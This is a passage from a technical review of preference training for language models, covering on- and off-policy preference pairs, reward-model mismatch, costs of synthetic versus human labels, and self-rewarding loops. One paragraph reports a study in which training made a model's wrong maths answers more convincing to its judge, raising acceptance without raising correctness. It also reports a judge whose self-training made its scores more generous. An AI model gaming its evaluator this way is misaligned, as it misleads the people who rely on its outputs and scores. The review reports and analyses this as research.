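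Two features of the design limit these results. The team had first trained the starting policy on all the responses in the datasets, so the original offline pairs were nearly on-policy at the start. The experiment therefore shows the harm from drifting away from the data and may understate the harm from starting with mismatched data. The online policy also had a more accurate judge, because the separate preference model classified pairs better than the offline policy did through its implied rewards. But a policy's accuracy on the fixed pairs had little relation to its win rate. The online policies wrote better responses while classifying the dataset's pairs correctly less than half the time, and none of the policies ranked its own samples significantly better than chance. These results are a reason not to use DPO's implied reward as a judge, but they don't apply to a policy that judges through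 a written prompt.

Tang and colleagues also trained policies of 3 and 11 billion parameters with the same small preference model. The online advantage shrank slowly as the policy grew, and it isn't clear whether it would disappear. Larger policies may need fresh pairs less, as the length experiments suggest. The small preference model may also have limited the large online policies, in which case a better preference model would widen the gap again.

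### Where pairs from other models do better

On-policy sampling can't teach an answer that the policy never produces. If a model solves a problem once in a thousand tries, 64 samples contain a correct solution only about 6% of the time, while a stronger model could supply one immediately. Good responses were also rare in the length experiments, but there the policy could reach them by gradually shortening its answers.

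Pairs of very different responses can also give a cleaner training signal. When Tajwar and colleagues trained the small Pythia model with DPO, the probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses both fell. When they trained Mistral-7B on pairs from models of different ability, such as GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, the probability of the chosen response rose and that of the rejected one fell. They attribute the difference to the greater contrast within the pairs and the larger model, but they changed both at once.

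In 2025 Geng and colleagues extended the idea of contrast by proposing the delta learning hypothesis, that a model learns from the difference in quality within a pair, so both responses can be worse than what it already writes. They trained 8-billion-parameter models on pairs with a chosen response from a 3-billion-parameter model and a rejected one from a 1.5-billion-parameter model, and matched the results of a recipe that relied on much stronger models. The developers of the open Olmo 3 models applied the same principle, pairing responses from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with ones from a 0.6-billion-parameter version. The larger model's response is assumed to be better, so no judge has to compare the two.

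This seems to conflict with Tang and colleagues, who found that a larger difference within the pair did not help by itself. One possible explanation is that an 8-billion-parameter model generalises better from unfamiliar text than a small T5 model. Another is that a stronger policy still assigns fairly high probability to weaker models' mistakes, but not to the polished responses of a much better policy. No experiment here distinguishes between these explanations.

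Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Criterion-Activated Preference Synthesis*, had good results with pairs from a pool of models. Their method, CAPS, starts from a written standard such as "cite primary sources":

1. A model writes prompts for which the standard might matter.
2. The pool produces 20 responses to each prompt.
3. A judge scores every response twice, once against the standard and once for overall quality without seeing the standard.
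4. The method keeps a prompt only if responses that meet the standard also tend to have higher overall quality.
5. For each possible pair, it compares the gap on the standard, $\Delta_A$, with the gap in overall quality, $\Delta_B$, and keeps the pair if

$$\frac{\Delta_A}{\max(\Delta_A, \Delta_B)} \ge 0.6$$

A pair with $\Delta_A = 3$ and $\Delta_B = 6$ scores 0.5 and drops out because something other than the standard probably explains much of the difference. The remaining pairs must also meet limits on quality and gap size.

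The team trained two Qwen3 models with DPO on 20,000 of these pairs and compared them with models trained on 35,000 human-labelled pairs from the HelpSteer3 dataset.

| Model and training data | IFBench (instructions) | AlpacaEval | Creative Writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 25.7 | 57.0 | 59.0 |
| Human pairs | 32.3 | 66.5 | 59.0 |
| CAPS pairs | 35.0 | 68.6 | 74.5 |
| Qwen3-14B, untrained | 27.7 | 63.2 | 70.4 |
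| Human pairs | 34.7 | 71.2 | 68.1 |
| CAPS pairs | 38.3 | 72.5 | 79.7 |

"Untrained" means before preference training. The larger model gained less from CAPS than the smaller one on AlpacaEval (9.3 points against 11.6) and creative writing (9.2 against 15.5), but slightly more on IFBench (10.7 against 9.3). Each result comes from a single training run, so the small differences are weak evidence.

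The contrast within the pairs seems to matter more than access to better text. Training Qwen3-8B to imitate answers from two stronger models lowered its IFBench score from 25.7 to 24.3 with one and 23.3 with the other, though those answers were to different prompts, so the comparison isn't exact. Filtering also matters. On a Chinese legal benchmark, random pairs from the response pool lowered the score from 41.3 to 33.4, while the full method raised it to 47.9. The paper shows that carefully selected off-policy pairs can beat human ones, but it doesn't compare them with pairs that Qwen3 wrote itself, so it's unclear whether on-policy pairs would have done even better.

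Fixed pairs may also be safer when the judge is a poor fit for the task, as in CroCo's Danish tests.

### Reward models need to fit the policy too

The source of the data matters for the reward model as well as the policy, as the West-of-N results suggested. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) found in *RewardBench 2* that a mismatch between reward model and policy can do a lot of damage even when the reward model scores very well on a fixed test.

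Their benchmark has 1,865 prompts, most with one right response and three wrong ones. They first used 113 reward models to pick the best of 16 responses from Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. The reward models' benchmark scores correlated strongly (0.87) with the quality of their picks. They then trained the same Tulu model by reinforcement learning against 17 of the reward models. The starting policy averaged 54.1 over nine tasks, and a version trained with DPO on the preference data used for many of the reward models averaged 60.3. Reward models that matched the policy brought it to about 60.3 too, whether they scored 49.8 or 68.5 on the benchmark.

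Results dropped sharply when the reward model came from a different branch of the model family, even if its benchmark score was among the highest. They also dropped when the reward model's training prompts differed from those used in reinforcement learning. The branches, Tulu 3 and Llama 3.1 Instruct, share an 8-billion-parameter base model and differ only in their later training.

Static accuracy predicted the best-of-16 results even when the sample included mismatched reward models. The mismatched models could therefore probably rank the starting policy's responses well enough, and probably had problems only once training had moved the policy away from its starting point. Malik and colleagues don't establish why a shared origin helps. If the effect carries over to prompted judges, self-judging has an advantage, because a policy and its frozen copy always share an origin.

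A more direct remedy is to keep updating the reward model on what the policy writes. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Flip Side of RLHF*, do this without any new human or outside labels. Their method, SAVE, gives the reward model a second output, $V(x)$, which estimates the average score of the policy's responses to a prompt. Each training step has four parts:

1. The policy writes a group of responses to each prompt and the reward model scores them.
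2. The method subtracts $V(x)$ from each score, discards responses close to the average, and sorts the rest into those above and those below it.
3. An update to the reward model pushes the first group further above $V(x)$ and the second further below, and $V(x)$ is then refitted to the group's average score.
4. The policy trains on the updated scores.

With only one response on each side, the update amounts to two Bradley-Terry comparisons, each between a response and an imaginary average response. The threshold for discarding responses starts high and falls to zero, so the early updates use only clear cases.

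The team started from a strong 3-billion-parameter reward model and measured its average accuracy on six benchmarks.

| Further training of the reward model | With a 3B policy | With a 4B policy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.0 | 76.0 |
| More training on fixed pairs | 76.4 | 76.4 |
| Highest- against lowest-scored response | 76.0 | 76.1 |
| SAVE, policy frozen | 76.4 | 76.5 |
| SAVE, policy also training | 76.7 | 77.3 |

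The gains are small but carried over to the policy. When the team trained a fresh copy of the 4-billion-parameter policy against the improved reward model, the policy's length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 win rate rose from 50.0% to 54.2%. Training against the original reward model raised it to 51.7%.

Pairing the highest- and lowest-scored responses had no effect in this baseline, although it worked well in Pace and colleagues' West-of-N. In West-of-N, a more accurate comparison model labelled the pairs, and half the training mix was human pairs. The baseline's reward model was trained on pairs it had labelled itself, with no human data mixed in. Wang and colleagues point out that the top and bottom responses may be equally good, in which case training pushes apart two scores that should be the same.

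They also suggest that stronger policies provide more informative responses, because the 4-billion-parameter policy led to the better reward model. This would matter for the question of scale, but the evidence is weak because the two policies come from different model generations and the difference depended on the reinforcement learning algorithm. With one alternative algorithm, the larger policy's lead shrank from 0.6 points to 0.4, and with another, the smaller policy led by 0.1.

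### What a fixed budget buys

The largest advantage of synthetic pairs is their price, which was left out of the comparisons so far. In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) compared human and synthetic pairs at equal total cost, training three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on each kind. An 8-billion-parameter Tulu model wrote both responses in every synthetic pair, and Qwen3-32B labelled the pair by majority vote over 32 judgements. A synthetic pair cost $0.0102 for helpfulness and $0.0194 for summaries. They assumed that a human pair cost $1.30, based on what an earlier project had paid crowdworkers.

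| Budget | Synthetic helpfulness pairs | Synthetic summary pairs | Human pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 9,800 | 5,200 | 76 |
| $400 | 39,200 | 20,600 | 307 |
| $1,000 | 98,000 | 51,500 | 769 |
| $13,000 | not tested | not tested | 10,000 |

Almost all the cost of the synthetic data came from judging it. Writing the helpfulness data cost about $16, and judging it cost about $1,053. With one judgement per pair instead of 32, each helpfulness pair would have cost about a twentieth of a cent, but the labels would have been noisier.

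For every model and both tasks, synthetic pairs matched or beat human ones at each budget where the team tested both. But most of their benefit came within the first few hundred dollars for helpfulness and the first $100 for summaries. More data could also do harm, as it did at the $1,000 level, where Olmo-3-7B's helpfulness win rate fell from 87.6% to 79.4% and the share of its responses that broke off mid-sentence rose from 5.5% to 17.5%.

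Human helpfulness data from HelpSteer3 improved the models slowly but kept improving them. At a cost of $13,000, the data overtook the best synthetic result for Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, but not for Olmo-3-7B. This may be partly why large developers still pay for human comparisons. But human preferences inferred from Reddit votes left all three models below their untrained baselines, probably because votes also depend on humour and visibility, and because forum comments don't read like an assistant's answers.

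For summaries, human pairs never matched synthetic ones. Llama-3.1-8B reached a win rate of 72% with synthetic pairs and 59% with $13,000 of human pairs. The higher price of human pairs doesn't fully explain the gap, because Qwen-2.5-7B did worse with 12,000 of them than with roughly 10,000 to 20,000 synthetic pairs, which cost a few hundred dollars. Qwen's win rate fell from 41% to 20% after the first 230 human pairs and took about 6,000 to recover.

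Part of the gap in summaries may come from how the team measured quality. The judge was another language model, instructed to put format and conciseness ahead of coverage, and models trained on human summaries wrote longer ones, averaging 213 tokens against 92. When two of the researchers judged 50 summary comparisons, they agreed only 60% of the time, so there was no firm human standard for checking the judge.

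Combining the two sources didn't help either. The team split $13,000 between them, with 95% to 99% going to human data, and the average result almost never beat that of the better source alone. For summaries, Llama-3.1-8B scored between 52% and 56% with every mixture, lower than with either source alone.

The early plateau doesn't show that on-policy data would stop helping at the same point, because these pairs came from a fixed, fairly small generator and judge that were separate from the models in training. Training each model on the chosen responses before DPO brought it closer to the data, but the generator never adapted to the model's new mistakes. Banerjee and colleagues think the quality of the synthetic data limits the gains, and that a stronger generator or judge could raise that limit.

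The CAPS results partly support this, since a stronger judge, a more varied pool of writers and careful filtering produced synthetic pairs that beat 35,000 pairs from the same human dataset. But the gains levelled off when Wang and colleagues fixed the number of written standards at 5,000. On IFBench, 3,000 synthetic pairs matched 5,000 human ones, and 6,500 did slightly better than 10,000 human ones. Increasing to 10,000 or 13,000 synthetic pairs from the same standards added very little. New pairs seem to need new standards or prompts to help much. Similarly, reward models in Hou and colleagues' experiments gained most from more varied prompts.

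Better synthetic pairs also cost more. For its medical data, CAPS made 5.38 million calls to the judge, which cost an estimated $1,600 to $1,900, and kept 2,000 pairs. That is 80 to 95 cents per pair, not far below the $1.30 that Banerjee and colleagues assumed for a human pair. The medical standards were unusually hard to turn into usable prompts, so other subjects should be cheaper.

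## Self-rewarding language models over repeated rounds

A self-rewarding language model writes several responses to a prompt, scores them itself, trains on the best and worst as a preference pair, then repeats the process with the updated model. Banerjee and colleagues kept the generator and judge fixed, but in a self-rewarding loop both change every round. Ideally, a better model is also a better judge and so makes better pairs for the next round. But the model also trains on its own errors of judgement and can repeat them when it labels new pairs. Most published runs stop after two to four rounds, and several had already levelled off or got worse by then.

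### The original loop

*Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024) introduced the method using the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. The team started with two small datasets from Open Assistant, a public collection of conversations in which people wrote and ranked the responses. The first contained 3,200 prompts with top-ranked responses, for ordinary supervised training. The second contained 1,630 examples of judging, each with a written assessment and a score. The model wrote these assessments because no human had, and the team kept those whose scores matched the human rankings.

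Each later round had four steps:

1. A separate, fixed chat model wrote new prompts.
2. The current model sampled four responses to each prompt.
3. The same model scored each response three times, and the team averaged the scores.
4. The highest- and lowest-scored responses became a pair, unless their scores were equal, and the model trained on the pairs with DPO.

The scoring prompt lists five points a response can earn, for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise, and tells the model to write a short justification before giving the total. Before any training in judging, the model using this prompt ranked 65.1% of response pairs the same way people had, compared with only 26.6% when the prompt described five levels of quality and told it to choose the best match.

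| Model | Trained on | Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo | Judging accuracy | Average length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Human seed data | 9.9% | 78.7% | 1,092 |
| Second | 3,964 self-labelled pairs | 15.4% | 80.4% | 1,552 |
| Third | 6,942 more self-labelled pairs | 20.4% | 81.7% | 2,552 |

Only two of the paper's three iterations used self-labelled pairs. In direct comparisons judged by GPT-4, the second model beat the first 55.5% of the time and lost 11.7%, and the third beat the second 47.7% of the time and lost 12.5%. The researchers' own blind comparisons of responses to 50 prompts showed the same trend.

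The model's judging improved in the later rounds even though they added no examples of judging. But the seed judging examples, which relied on human rankings, had already raised accuracy from 65.1% to 78.7%, and the two self-labelled rounds added only 3 points. With 541 test examples, each accuracy is uncertain by roughly 1.7 points, so the 3-point gain is modest evidence that the judge improved itself. Without the seed judging examples, nearly all scores converged to 4 out of 5, and the two rounds produced only 541 and 429 usable pairs.

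Responses more than doubled in length, and AlpacaEval's raw win rate tends to favour longer answers, so part of the gain may come from length. Accuracy on GSM8K fell from 60.3% to 57.7% over the two rounds, which suggests the gains in open-ended writing did not carry over to maths. Yuan and colleagues also used an outside model, Anthropic's Claude 2, to decide when to stop training within each round. That check could have caught some overoptimisation that the model's own scores would have missed.

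### Training the judge as well

DPO on pairs of responses trains a model to write, and any improvement in judging is a side effect. Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Meta-Rewarding Language Models*, suspected that this was why self-rewarding saturates quickly. In their method, the model also acts as a meta-judge, which compares two judgements of the same response:

1. The model scores each response 11 times, and the method picks the response to each prompt whose scores vary most.
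2. The model compares pairs of those judgements, in both orders, and says which one follows the scoring rules better.
3. The method turns the wins into Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players.
4. The highest- and lowest-rated judgements form a pair, and the model trains on these pairs along with the usual pairs of responses.

The team ran four rounds on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with 5,000 prompts per round and seven responses per prompt. To limit length, they used the shortest response with a near-top score as the chosen one and the longest with a near-bottom score as the rejected one. The self-rewarding baseline had the same kind of length control. The win rates below are AlpacaEval 2's length-controlled win rates, which correct for longer answers.

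| Round | Win rate, self-rewarding | Win rate, meta-rewarding | Agreement with people, self-rewarding | Agreement with people, meta-rewarding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 25.5% | 25.5% | 63.2% | 63.2% |
| 1 | 26.9% | 27.9% | 63.0% | 57.7% |
| 2 | 30.4% | 32.7% | 64.1% | 66.6% |
| 3 | 34.9% | 35.5% | 60.2% | 63.4% |
| 4 | 35.5% | 39.4% | 61.5% | 63.0% |

Plain self-rewarding gained only 0.6 points in the fourth round, while meta-rewarding gained 4.0. Whether better judging was the reason is less clear. The judge's agreement with human rankings peaked in the second round and then returned to its starting level. Wu and colleagues attribute the decline to a growing difference between the model's responses and the human ones in the test. On pairs written by the original model, the final meta-rewarding judge agreed with GPT-4 57.4% of the time and the self-rewarding judge 53.0%, but with only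 170 pairs, the difference could easily be chance. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of harder prompts, meta-rewarding finished at 29.1% and self-rewarding at 27.3%, with a margin of error of about 2 points each.

The team trained the judge only in the first two rounds because the meta-judge had become biased. When two judgements gave different scores, the meta-judge chose the higher one 63% of the time in the first round and 98% in the second. It also increasingly chose whichever judgement came first. Training on these choices made the judge more generous. Its average score for responses from the original model, which hadn't changed, rose from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5. The judge also started giving scores such as 4.75 and 4.9, which preserved some distinctions near the top of the scale, although the instructions allowed only whole numbers.

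### Why later rounds add less

Each round of DPO improves a model's worst sample along with its best. *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Wang, Wang et al., 2025) measured this by running plain self-rewarding on Llama-3.1-8B and scoring the pairs with GPT-4o-mini. The score difference between chosen and rejected responses shrank ninefold over four rounds, and the model's internal representations of the two became more alike. *AIPO* (2024) also found that self-generated pairs are unusually similar and hard for reward models to rank.

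The gradient of the DPO loss shows one effect of this. For a single pair, it is

$$-\beta\,\big(1-\sigma(\hat r)\big)\,\big(\nabla \log \pi(y_c \mid x) - \nabla \log \pi(y_r \mid x)\big)$$

where $\hat r$ is the policy's implied reward for the chosen response minus that for the rejected one. At the start of a round $\hat r$ is zero, so the first bracket is one half. If the two responses are nearly the same, the terms in the second bracket almost cancel. Wang and colleagues prove that the size of the second bracket is at most a constant times the distance between the two internal representations, and conclude that training must stall. But their constant depends on the pair and the model, and they don't show that it stays bounded as training continues. Common training algorithms also rescale small gradients, so a weak signal does not necessarily mean small steps.

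A larger problem is probably that the labels become unreliable. Suppose a judge's score for each response has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. The error in the difference between two scores then has a standard deviation of about 0.71 points, and the label is right with probability $\Phi(\text{true gap}/0.71)$, as in the West-of-N example.

| True gap in quality | Labels right, one judgement each | Labels right, average of 11 judgements each |
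|---|---|---|
| 1.8 points | 99% | nearly 100% |
| 0.9 points | 90% | nearly 100% |
| 0.45 points | 74% | 98% |
| 0.2 points | 61% | 83% |

The gap between the two responses shrinks ninefold from the first row to the last, as it did for Llama-3.1-8B. With one judgement per response, 39% of the labels in the last row are wrong. Averaged over right and wrong labels, the chosen response is better than the rejected one by about 1.78 points in the first row and 0.045 in the last, so the model learns about one-fortieth as much from each pair.

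If half of the judge's error variance comes from a fixed bias that averaging can't remove, such as a preference for lists, the bottom-right figure falls from 83% to 65%. A fixed bias also determines more of the labels as responses become more alike. For example, a judge that gives longer answers an extra 0.3 points can reverse a true gap of 0.2 points but not one of 1.8.

This may help explain why length keeps growing in these loops, though length can also grow without self-judging. In *Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization* (2024), an external reward model labelled the pairs, and both win rate and length rose quickly over the rounds unless the training included a length penalty.

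When scores bunch near the top of the scale, real differences are hard to see. Suppose a judge gives a good response 5 points nine times out of ten, gives a slightly worse one 5 points eight times out of ten, and otherwise gives either one 4 points. If each response is judged three times, the averages tie 47% of the time and the pair can't be used. When the averages differ, the label is right only 72% of the time.

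Wrong labels can also reinforce themselves. Wang, He and colleagues (2024), in *CREAM*, studied a loop that ranks responses by DPO's implied reward, which measures how much more likely training has made a response. Suppose two equally good responses each have a probability of 10%, and an arbitrary label raises one to 20% and lowers the other to 5%. The first now has the higher implied reward, so the next round will choose it again, although the only evidence for it is the earlier arbitrary label. The team proves that a loop of this type converges, but this only means that the model and its labels come to agree, whether or not the labels are right. (*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) offers a theory for the related case in which a response's own log-probability is the reward.)

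Prompted judges can fail in a similar way. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained Qwen3 models on maths problems from GSM8K with most of their reasoning suppressed. The share of answers that the judge accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed at 20%. Since only wrong answers can be wrongly accepted, the acceptance rate can't exceed accuracy by more than the model's error rate. That limit is 80 points for a model that is right 20% of the time and 10 points for one that is right 90% of the time. A stronger model therefore has less room for this failure on a given task.

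### Remedies with and without outside information

CREAM uses disagreement between successive versions of the model as a sign that labels are unreliable. In each round, the current and previous versions both rank five responses to every prompt. If they agree on 8 of the 10 possible pairs for a prompt, its consistency is 0.8. The method averages this figure over all prompts to get $C$ and trains on

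$$C\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y_c \succ y_r) + (1-C)\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y_r \succ y_c)$$

With $C = 0.8$, the loss is lowest when the model prefers the chosen response with 80% probability, so training no longer pushes it towards certainty. Because $C$ is the same for every pair in a round, the method reduces confidence on all pairs, not only those with doubtful labels.

The team tested CREAM on Llama-3, with roughly 8 billion parameters, on five science, common sense and maths benchmarks. Average accuracy was 80.2% after supervised training. Plain self-rewarding raised it to 81.0% after one round of preference training, but it fell to 68.6% by the fifth. CREAM peaked at 83.7% in the third round and was still at 82.7% in the fifth. This is the clearest evidence that repeated self-rewarding can seriously reduce accuracy and that a method without outside information can prevent most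 of the loss. Plain self-rewarding used the implied reward as its judge here, which may be more prone to this feedback than a written prompt. However, a prompted judge also did badly, with performance falling in the first round.

CREAM's first-round result makes its success harder to interpret. Average consistency in that round was only 0.39, so the loss gave more weight to the reversed labels than to the original ones, yet accuracy still rose by 1.5 points. At least in that round, the gain can't have come from training toward the model's own rankings.

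The weaker Llama-2, at 7 billion parameters, needed outside information to improve much. Two rounds of plain self-rewarding lowered its accuracy from 49.4% to 40.1%. CREAM brought it to 50.5%, while an external reward model helped by the benchmarks' answer labels brought it to 59.4%. For Llama-3, CREAM did slightly better than the external reward model after two rounds, 83.4% against 82.1%. *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) applies a similar idea within a single model, using agreement between its internal reward signals. Neither method can detect an error that all the signals share.

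Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*, also rank responses by the implied reward. Their method, DICE, subtracts a length penalty from that reward and mixes in pairs from the model's original DPO training. Without the penalty, chosen responses averaged 1,031 characters longer than rejected ones, and with it they averaged 21 characters shorter. Length-controlled win rates rose by 8.0 points for a 7-billion-parameter Zephyr model and 9.4 points for an 8-billion-parameter Llama-3 model, though performance dropped in a third round.

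These gains are surprising because Tang and colleagues found that policies ranked their own samples no better than chance by implied reward. DICE started from larger models that had already been through a full round of DPO, and the replayed pairs gave it a second source of labels. Those pairs come from UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 rated the responses, although Chen and colleagues call them human preference data. DICE therefore keeps using a stronger model's judgement.

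*Self-Taught Evaluators* (2024), from Meta, trains a judge on pairs of responses whose labels follow from how the responses were made. A model answers a prompt and then a slightly altered version of it. The second response may be well written, but it counts as worse because it misses the original request. The model judges each pair several times, and the method then trains it only on the judgements that match the known label and repeats the process. This raised Llama-3-70B-Instruct's accuracy on RewardBench from 75.4% to 88.3% without human preference labels. The method avoids circularity because the judge's own opinion doesn't decide which response is labelled better. But the judge mainly learns to notice when a response misses the request, while late in a self-rewarding loop both responses in a pair often address it.

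Temporal self-rewarding tries to restore the contrast between the chosen and rejected responses in each pair. It takes the rejected response from the original model if that model's worst sample scores lower than the current model's. It then trains a temporary "future" model on these pairs and uses that model's best response as the chosen one if it scores higher. The current model does all the scoring, so the loop adds no new outside judgement. On Llama-3.1-8B, two such rounds used about as much compute as four ordinary ones and gave a length-controlled win rate of 27.9%, compared with 19.9% for plain self-rewarding. Four rounds that changed only the rejected responses gave 25.7%, so most of the gain came from using the original model's rejected responses.

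| Remedy | What it adds to the loop | New outside information during the rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Meta-Rewarding | The model's comparisons of its own judgements | None |
| CREAM | Rankings by the previous version | None |
| DICE | Replayed pairs and a length penalty | GPT-4's ratings |
| Self-Taught Evaluators | Labels that follow from how the responses were made | No preference labels |
| Temporal self-rewarding | Responses from older and newer versions | None |

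"None" applies only to the rounds themselves. Meta-Rewarding started with judging examples based on human rankings, and the temporal method started with examples that GPT-4o had checked.

An external judge can still produce better results than the model's own scores, but not always. In their temporal study, Wang and colleagues replaced the 8-billion-parameter model's own scores with those of AutoJ-13B, a model trained for judging, and the best Arena-Hard score for plain self-rewarding rose from 9.4 to 13.8. But when Wu and colleagues used a 34-billion-parameter reward model in their first round, the win rate was 24.6%, compared with 27.9% with the model's own scores. They suspect the external reward model favoured longer answers.

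### Rounds and model size

The temporal study also ran both methods on Llama models of three sizes, using the same seed data and each model as its own judge. This comparison addresses the question of scale more directly than the experiments in which only the policy or only the judge increased in size. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

| Model size | Start | Plain self-rewarding | Temporal self-rewarding |
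|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 3.0% | 3.4% | 3.4% |
| 8 billion | 8.7% | 19.9% | 27.9% |
| 70 billion | 20.0% | 35.6% | 38.7% |

Plain self-rewarding added more points for larger models: 0.4 for the smallest, 11.2 for the 8-billion-parameter model and 15.6 for the 70-billion one. This pattern is partly due to the measure, because a model that starts near zero has to improve a lot to gain a few points. The odds of winning rose by a factor of 2.6 for the 8-billion model and 2.2 for the 70-billion one. The smallest model improved very little by either measure. On Arena-Hard, the 70-billion model gained far more, rising from 13.0 to 38.9, while the 8-billion one rose from 6.3 to 8.8.

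The largest model also kept improving for longer. In the fourth round, its Arena-Hard score rose from 34.8 to 38.9, while the 8-billion-parameter model's score fell from 9.4 to 8.8. The temporal method raised the largest model's AlpacaEval win rate by only 3.1 points, compared with 8.0 for the 8-billion-parameter model. Perhaps a larger model's responses stay different enough to rank for more rounds, but the team measured the ninefold narrowing of these differences only on the 8-billion-parameter model.

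## Reasoning tasks with known answers, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters

Most self-rewarding experiments used another language model to measure progress, so they couldn't show how much better the same model would have become with correct ("oracle") labels. A program can check every answer to maths problems and logic puzzles, so researchers can train one copy of a model on its own labels and another on oracle labels, then measure how much of the possible gain the first copy achieves. In one test on logic puzzles, a 4-billion-parameter model gained the most points from its own labels, but a 12-billion-parameter model came closest to the result with oracle labels.

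### The generation-verification gap

A model can learn from its own labels only if it is better at picking out good responses than at writing them. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measured this advantage before any training took place. They had a model write many responses to each prompt and judge them, then compared the responses it accepted with its average response. The difference is the generation-verification gap:

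$$\mathrm{gap}(f,g) = J(f_g) - J(f)$$

The model $f$ writes responses and the model $g$ judges them. $J(f)$ is the average accuracy of all of $f$'s responses, and $J(f_g)$ is the average accuracy of those that $g$ accepts. In self-judging, $f$ and $g$ are the same model. If 60% of all responses are right and 70% of the accepted ones are, the gap $J(f_g) - J(f)$ is 10 percentage points.

A model that is right 99% of the time can have a gap of at most 1 point, so Song and colleagues also define a relative gap. For each prompt, they divide the gap by the share of wrong responses, then average over the prompts. In the example, the relative gap is 10/40, or 25%.

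The relative gap tends to rise with accuracy even if the judge gets no better. Suppose a model answers a prompt correctly with probability $p$, and the judge accepts a share $a$ of the right responses and a share $b$ of the wrong ones. The relative gap is then

$$\frac{p\,(a-b)}{p\,a + (1-p)\,b}$$

With a judge that accepts 90% of right responses and 60% of wrong ones, this gives:

| Accuracy before filtering | Accuracy of accepted responses | Gap | Relative gap |
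|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14.3% | 4.3 points | 5% |
| 50% | 60.0% | 10.0 points | 20% |
| 90% | 93.1% | 3.1 points | 31% |

A judge that throws out 40% of wrong responses hardly changes the mix when nearly every response is wrong, but it cuts the error rate by about a third when few are. A rising relative gap therefore doesn't prove that larger models are better judges.

Song and colleagues measured the gap in seven families of models before any instruction tuning, sampling 128 responses per prompt and judging each one once. They compared several ways of judging. In multiple choice, a response's score is the probability the model gives to "Correct" rather than "Incorrect". In the written methods, the model gives a short justification, then either a score from 1 to 10 or a verdict of correct or incorrect. In a tournament, the model compares responses two at a time and the winners advance.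 The table shows the results on GSM8K for Qwen-1.5, the family with the most sizes.

| Size | Accuracy | Gap, written score | Relative gap, written score | Relative gap, written verdict | Relative gap, multiple choice | Relative gap, tournament |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 11.3% | 0.0 | −0.1% | 0.0% | −1.6% | 0.6% |
| 1.8B | 32.8% | 1.0 | 3.1% | 4.5% | 4.0% | −0.4% |
| 4B | 50.2% | 2.1 | 6.9% | 8.2% | 9.3% | 5.2% |
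| 7B | 53.2% | 1.8 | 5.5% | 14.1% | 15.8% | 10.3% |
| 14B | 63.9% | 1.7 | 8.0% | 7.8% | −15.5% | 12.2% |
| 32B | 70.3% | 1.8 | 8.4% | 15.3% | −6.7% | −4.6% |
| 72B | 74.6% | 2.5 | 15.0% | 21.8% | 18.7% | 32.1% |

(The written score uses a cut-off of 8. Multiple choice keeps only the responses scored highest for each prompt.)

Song and colleagues conclude that with a suitable method, such as the written score, the relative gap rises steadily with pretraining compute. They conjecture that it rises in proportion to the logarithm of that compute. "Steadily" is a little too strong for Qwen-1.5, where the relative gap dips at 7 billion parameters with the written score and falls by almost half at 14 billion with the written verdict. With multiple choice, filtering made the 14- and 32-billion-parameter models worse. In the Qwen-2, Llama-2 and Yi-1.5 families, the relative gap rose at every step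 in size with both written methods. The absolute gap also rose at every step in these three families with the written verdict, but with the written score it did so only in Llama-2. Song and colleagues saw no clear overall trend in the absolute gap.

Part of the rise probably comes from higher accuracy, as in the worked example, but another of their experiments shows that larger models are also better judges. The gap grew when they made only the judge larger, but making only the writer larger shrank it, because a stronger model's mistakes are harder to spot. The second result fits Hou and colleagues' finding that larger policies gain less from a reward model of fixed size. When a model judges its own answers, the writer and judge grow together and the two effects oppose each other, which may be why the absolute gap on GSM8K grows less regularly than the relative one.

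The trend is also less reliable in instruction-tuned models, the kind that developers usually train on preferences. Song and colleagues repeated part of the test on these models and found that the gap did not grow consistently with model size in Qwen-1.5-Chat or Qwen-2.5-Instruct. It did grow in Llama-2-Chat, but across only three sizes. Some instruction-tuned models have already been through a form of self-improvement, which may have narrowed the gap.

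Combining methods helped for most model sizes. The 72-billion-parameter Qwen-2 model's gap rose from 2.5 points with the best single method to 3.7 when it accepted only responses that passed multiple choice and both written checks.

On some tasks, self-judging adds little or nothing below a certain model size. One such task is 4-by-4 sudoku, where checking a solution should be much easier than finding one. Filtering raised the accuracy of the 72-billion-parameter Qwen-2 model from 8.8% to 25.8%, but the gain was close to zero for the versions with 7 billion parameters or fewer. Llama-3.1 showed the same pattern, with a gain of 5.5 points at 70 billion parameters and none at 8 billion. Evidently the smaller models in both families couldn't carry out the check.

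### Facts follow a different pattern

Song and colleagues found almost no gap at any model size on trivia questions from the Natural Questions dataset, and every model gained less than 1 point. They suggest that a model either has the fact or doesn't, so checking the answer adds little.

Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, dispute this. They taught eight open models of 3 to 14 billion parameters invented facts, such as the name of a cure for a made-up disease. The training text stated each fact in ten different ways. After every pass through the text, they tested whether the model could produce each fact and, separately, whether it could judge a proposed answer. Every model could check facts before it could produce them. The gap usually closed with more training, and closed faster in the larger models. After further training on unrelated facts, the models' ability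 to produce the invented facts collapsed, while their ability to check them declined much less.

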